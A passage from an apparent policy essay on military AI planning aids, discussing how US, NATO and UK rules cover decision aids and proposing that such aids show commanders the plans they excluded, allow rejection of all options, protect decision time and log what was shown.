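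Two analyses differ on how much the directive should change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) notes that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by whether it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". That could describe software as well as drones, but people still apply it mainly to drones. The paper argues that the definition should include software that selects targets and directs force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues for tightening the existing definitions instead.

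Even the broader definition would probably leave out the convoy aid, because a commander still makes the choice and the aid doesn't engage targets. The definition depends on whether a person intervenes, not on how many options that person could see.

The criticisms above concern the directive's 2023 text. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the order made some Democrats in Congress fear that the administration wanted to weaken safety procedures and human input.

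The memorandum applies to all AI that US national security agencies adopt, so it covers decision aids. It requires them to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability to include the ability to monitor how a system works and correct it when necessary. A commander could reasonably argue that nobody can monitor and correct an aid without knowing which options it has removed, but the memorandum doesn't require a list of them. Its clause holding commanders accountable concerns privacy, free speech and other civil liberties, not how they choose between plans.

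The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, also cover more than weapons, but enforcement looks weak. The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the Pentagon's AI office had problems with staffing and with coordinating this work. The office that oversees responsible use had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials acknowledged projects don't always follow the guidelines closely.

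Congress has been more specific about weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a provision on waivers under Directive 3000.09. The provision adds legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons to an existing notification rule. The rule would not apply to a planning aid that leaves the airlift off a list.

NATO and the UK also have general principles that apply to decision aids. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021, include traceability and the ability to switch a system off if it behaves unexpectedly. The UK Ministry of Defence's principles, published in 2022, include clear human responsibility and an appropriate understanding of the system. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, covers how British defence organisations should apply them. Both sets of principles could support a requirement to show excluded plans, but they leave much of the detail to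 the people who design and buy the software.

### Showing what the aid removed

Talbert proposes three safeguards for strike decisions. The person who finds a target should not be the one who authorises the attack. The screen should hide the AI's confidence until the analyst has recorded a first judgment. Whoever authorises a strike should give a one-sentence reason. Talbert admits that these safeguards take time and people, and that units under pressure may treat them as a formality.

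These measures mostly help people judge the options already on the screen. Hiding a confidence score, for example, doesn't reveal a plan that the AI left out. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that people carefully review every AI-generated target, but this wouldn't cover targets that the AI failed to generate. Talbert recognises the problem and wants military doctrine to specify when software must show alternatives and uncertainty.

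For the convoy with ε = 0.2, the display could add a short table below the four available plans:

| Not available | Why | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|
| E: river crossing | 4 points below the best plan; the limit is 2.3 | Uses the least fuel and transport |
| F: airlift | 11.5 points below the best plan; the limit is 2.3 | Arrives first |

The last column matters most because a commander who has just heard that the base is about to fall will notice "Arrives first", but might ignore a plan described only as 11.5 points worse. If the aid has removed thousands of plans, it can show the best one for each route and let an officer open the rest.

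The table should also say who imposed each restriction. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, an analyst asks for strike options that use only aircraft already in the area. The only weapon available has a larger blast radius, which the system points out. The officer who authorises the strike should also see that the analyst excluded other aircraft, because it might be worth waiting for one with a smaller weapon.

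A list of removed plans can't include plans that the software never generated. If the right answer is to evacuate the garrison, the aid won't show that option at any tolerance, because it plans only deliveries. A line such as "This aid plans deliveries by road, river and air, not evacuations" would make that limit clear.

### Rejecting every option

Players in the wildfire game had to choose one of the squares the AI allowed. An aid should let the commander reject every plan, as the Army's paper process does, and make rejecting them all as easy as approving one. Talbert warns that people will approve by default if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one.

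A commander who rejects the options presented also needs a way to proceed. The commander could raise ε to 1 to see every option, return the problem to the staff, or enter the garrison's deadline as a hard limit, which would remove A to E and leave the airlift.

Letting people lift the restriction could reduce its benefit, because it worked in the game partly by preventing them from overruling the AI. If players unlocked the whole map in one game in five, and did no better in those games than unaided people, their overall advantage over unaided people would fall from about 30% to 24%, which is worse than the AI alone. Under the same assumption, unlocking the map in only about 6% of games would eliminate their small lead over the AI.

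That calculation assumes people overrule the AI for no good reason, but a commander who knows the base is about to fall has a good reason. Asking for a one-sentence reason could help distinguish "The base will fall before the trucks arrive" from a general dislike of airlifts. The aid should also ask for a reason when the commander approves a plan, or approval will remain the easier choice.

### Protecting time to decide

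Talbert accepts that missile defence may have to run at machine speed and wants to reserve deliberate delays for decisions with irreversible consequences. Sending a convoy falls between the two, since the commander may be able to recall the trucks for the first hour but not once they are under attack.

Protected time doesn't always delay the mission. If crews need half an hour to pack the supplies whichever plan is chosen, the commander can use ten minutes of that time to decide. Another officer could spend those ten minutes looking only at the excluded plans. Without a list of those plans, the commander and the officer would probably spend the extra time comparing A and D again.

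An on-screen timer won't protect this minimum time if the commander's superiors judge the headquarters by how quickly it acts. Those superiors would have to set the minimum themselves, say when it doesn't apply, and avoid penalising people who use it.

### Recording what the commander saw

If the only record is "Commander chose A", the decision looks like a free choice from six plans. But the commander may have chosen from only four, all by land, after the software removed the airlift under a tolerance that somebody set three months earlier. The record should therefore include the options shown, the options removed, the tolerance and weights, who set them, and how long the commander had to decide.

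Rosen and Anderson-Samways want logs, readable records of the AI's reasoning, and a named person accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. For a planning aid, the record should name both whoever set the tolerance and whoever approved the plan. A commander can answer for choosing the north road over the south track, but it is much harder to hold them responsible for not choosing an airlift if the aid ruled it out before showing them the options.

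Records can also help a headquarters choose a better tolerance. Straitouri and colleagues stored the map, the player's move and the result for every turn, so they could test their search on real games afterwards. They had games at many tolerances, including some with no restriction. But if a headquarters always blocks the airlift, its records will never show how well an airlift would have worked, and a mistake in the airlift's score could go uncorrected for years. Some exercises therefore need to run at ε = 1, with every plan available.
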